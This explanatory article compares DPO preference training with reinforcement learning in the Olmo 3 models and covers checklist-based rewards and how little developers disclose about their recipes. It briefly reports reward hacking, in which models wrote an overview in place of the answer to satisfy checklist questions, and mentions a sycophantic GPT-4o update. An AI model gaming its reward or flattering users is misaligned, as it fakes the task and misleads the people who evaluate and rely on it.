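DPO raised every model's AlpacaEval score, by 7 to 28 points. Reinforcement learning then lowered it for three of the four models, and the 1.5-point rise for the fourth could be noise. The team later continued the 32B Think run from 750 to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. IFBench rose from 47.6 to 68.1 and AIME 2025 from 72.5 to 78.1, but AlpacaEval fell from 74.2 to 69.1, the same score as before DPO. The AlpacaEval drop may exaggerate the loss in helpfulness, because style strongly affects AI judges' ratings.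 Still, it suggests that a long final stage can undo the gains from preference pairs, even when a judge scores the responses to some of the prompts.

### Does reinforcement learning make the pairs unnecessary?

Scores after successive stages can't show what would have happened without one of them. The Olmo team tested this directly by running 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B Think model with and without DPO first. These are averages over ten tests, which don't include AlpacaEval:

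| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points, reinforcement learning alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, so the model seems to have learned mostly different things from the two stages. However, the team ran each evaluation only once, and about a third of the advantage from including DPO comes from GPQA, one of the noisiest tests they used.

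The benefit varied by task. On tests that reinforcement learning didn't improve, such as AlpacaEval, the model trained with DPO kept its lead. On OMEGA, a math benchmark whose training problems are part of the reinforcement-learning data, both models ended up with similar scores. A developer who cares only about tasks with plenty of checkable training problems therefore has less reason to make preference pairs.

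DPO may also help the later reinforcement learning stage, which can only reward a correct answer if the policy sometimes writes one. The team gave the SFT and DPO models up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, and the DPO model solved a larger share at least once. This suggests that DPO did more than make the model consistent on problems it could already solve, because a lead from consistency alone should disappear with more attempts.

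Reinforcement learning also takes more computation than DPO, because the policy has to write new answers throughout training, while DPO uses answers that another model has already written. For the reasoning models, the new answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The reinforcement learning run for the 7B Think model took about 15 days at first, and six once the team had improved its software.

### Choosing the pairs and knowing when to stop

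For the Instruct models, the team compared pairs ordered by the larger-model rule with pairs ordered by GPT-4.1.

| Preference data | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | BBH | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 | 47.7 | 51.9 |
| Judged pairs | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| Rule-made pairs | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 | 49.5 | 57.6 |
| Both | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 | 66.9 | 60.4 |

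Models trained on rule-made pairs and on judged pairs have almost the same average score, but rule-made pairs are better for math and judged pairs do less damage to instruction following. A model trained on both kept both advantages. However, most of its lead comes from a jump of more than 13 points on the reasoning tasks in BBH, and without that test it is only one point ahead of the model trained on rule-made pairs.

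More pairs aren't always better. With rule-made pairs, AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores rose until the dataset reached about 75,000 to 100,000 examples, then levelled off or fell, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising at that point. The best dataset size therefore depended on the task, and the team tuned it along with the learning rate, since both affect how far training moves the model. The levelling off and decline agree with Geng and colleagues' theory that training on imperfect pairs helps at first but does harm if it goes on too long. Larger datasets did better in some earlier comparisons, such as TuluDPO against four smaller ones, but this doesn't contradict the theory because those datasets also differed in their prompts and answers.

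Choosing prompts by subject was surprisingly unreliable. Adding more coding prompts lowered the scores on coding tests. The team suggests that a prompt's subject is a poor guide to how much the two answers differ in the relevant skill. In the end, they made nine mixtures by hand and picked the one that scored best. In *Research in the Wild*, a set of slides on their work for Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert (2026) also describe prompt mixing as baffling.

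The slides also list side effects that benchmarks didn't reveal. Models in development introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Some did better on tests of hallucination (making up facts) but seemed to hallucinate more in use. Geng and Lambert trace this to a bias towards long answers.

The developers limited the difference in length between the two answers in a chat pair to correct that bias. This made the DPO model's answers much shorter but lowered its scores on MATH and AIME, where working through more steps helps. They accepted the lower scores because they almost always preferred the concise model in their own informal, unblinded trials.

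The concise model was the better starting point for reinforcement learning. A DPO model without length control had higher scores at the start but showed signs of instability earlier, while the concise model improved more steadily and finished ahead. For the 7B model, the team attributes this to the training limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, because a model that uses fewer tokens per step can get further within that limit.

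A checkpoint's score is therefore a poor predictor of how well the model will do after the next stage of training. Geng and Lambert also report this for SFT checkpoints, where one that scored lower than another before DPO could score well above it afterward, although the slides give no figures. Many papers compare SFT datasets by the scores of the SFT checkpoints, which can lead to choosing the wrong dataset for a pipeline that includes preference training.

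### Checklists instead of one overall judgement

Many requests include conditions that a program can't check, such as covering a particular cause or keeping a friendly tone. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) proposes turning each request into a list of yes-or-no questions and scoring an answer on each question. These lists are also called rubrics.

The researchers made checklists for 130,000 prompts from WildChat. For each prompt, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read answers of varying quality from smaller Qwen models, listed the ways an answer could fail, and gave each checklist question a weight from 0 to 100. Training with these checklists produced better models than training with checklists written from the prompt alone.

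The same 72B model then judges each answer on each question, also from 0 to 100. It does so 25 times, and the average becomes the score. If a program can check the condition exactly, its verdict (0 or 100) is averaged with the judge's score. Suppose someone asks for a warm thank-you note of exactly two sentences, and the checklist has two questions:

| Question | Weight | Note A: three sentences, very warm | Note B: two sentences, less warm |
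|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have exactly two sentences? | 100 | judge 80, program 0: 40 | judge 90, program 100: 95 |
| Is the tone warm? | 50 | judge 90 | judge 70 |
| Weighted average | | 56.7 | 86.7 |

The judge alone would have scored both notes at about 83.3, because it can't count sentences reliably. With the program's help, note B scores clearly higher.

The researchers still train on preference pairs, but they use these checklist scores to decide which answer is better. The policy writes two answers to each prompt, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen answer. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one checklist question and train on them with DPO.

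They compared this with other ways of labelling answers to the same prompts, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. InFoBench and FollowBench test models on requests with several conditions, many of which need a judge to check. The FollowBench figure is the share of answers that meet every condition.

| Test | Start | SFT on the 72B model's answers | DPO, Skywork labels | DPO, ArmoRM labels | DPO, same judge without a checklist | DPO, checklist |
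|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict scoring by prompt | 72.5 | 64.1 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 73.5 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard, corrected for style | 42.8 | 29.2 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 36.2 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The claim in the paper's title holds for requests with explicit conditions. Checklist labels gave the best result on all three tests of such requests, while both reward models lowered the IFEval and FollowBench scores shown here. But the Skywork reward model did better on the two general chat tests, adding 5.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 compared with 0.9 for the checklist. The checklist was the only method that didn't lower any of the scores, though its gains on strict IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 are too small to mean much.

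The comparison with the plain judge is the most informative, because both judges use the same 72B model and the same number of scores. The checklist added 8 points on InFoBench and 5 on FollowBench. One of the paper's examples suggests why. For Spanish translations of an English greeting, the plain judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of languages, while the judge with a checklist gave them about 95 and 0.

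The checklist helped most with conditions on content, such as a requirement that a forecast also account for inflation. The share of answers that met these conditions rose from 60.0% to 66.4% with the checklist, but fell to 52.8% with Skywork's labels. The researchers think checklists teach a model to attend to the whole request.

Checklists also have weaknesses. In early experiments, models sometimes wrote a general overview of an answer instead of the answer, which apparently satisfied enough of the questions. The researchers then added the same item to every checklist, asking whether the answer addresses the request directly, without unnecessary information and in a suitable tone. Such reward hacking is still a problem in reinforcement learning with rubrics, since *Rubric Dropout* (2026) and *Eat Your Precision* (2026) both propose ways to reduce it. Checklist scores were also much worse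 than reward models at picking the safer answer on RewardBench, so checklists don't replace safety training.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Scoring the answers took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. Using five scores per question instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit, except on FollowBench, where the gains became less consistent.

### What other developers use and disclose

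Practice varies among fully open projects. Instella-MoE, from 2026, keeps a DPO stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. Its last stage trains instruction following, then has the model learn from several teacher models on answers it writes itself. Instella-MoE's preference pairs came from Olmo's dataset, so its results aren't independent support for the Olmo recipe.

Other projects leave stages out. *Olmo 3* notes that SmolLM3 used SFT and preference training but no reinforcement learning, while OpenThoughts3 and S1, two earlier reasoning projects, used only SFT. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and the Olmo team's RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without SFT or preference pairs. The Olmo team built its RL-Zero models for research on reinforcement learning, not as everyday assistants.

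Some developers replace the preference stage with a generative reward model, a language model that assesses answers in words or with a score during reinforcement learning. The two approaches can also be combined. Olmo 3 has a DPO stage and uses this kind of judge for chat prompts. The judge has usually been through preference training itself, so a pipeline without any preference pairs can still depend on them indirectly.

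It is hard to say which approach is most common among the strongest models. Liu and colleagues list GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 among recent open-weight models, and write that the full training recipes for most such releases are undisclosed or only partly documented. Even when a report names the training stages, outsiders can't measure what the preference data added without that data and the checkpoints from before and after its use.

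Closed laboratories disclose even less. Liu and colleagues say that the training data, methods and evaluation protocols of models such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are opaque. Outsiders don't know how many comparisons these companies collect, how many come from people, or how much weight the companies give to preferences compared with checkable rewards. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update was a rare exception, published only because the update had gone wrong.
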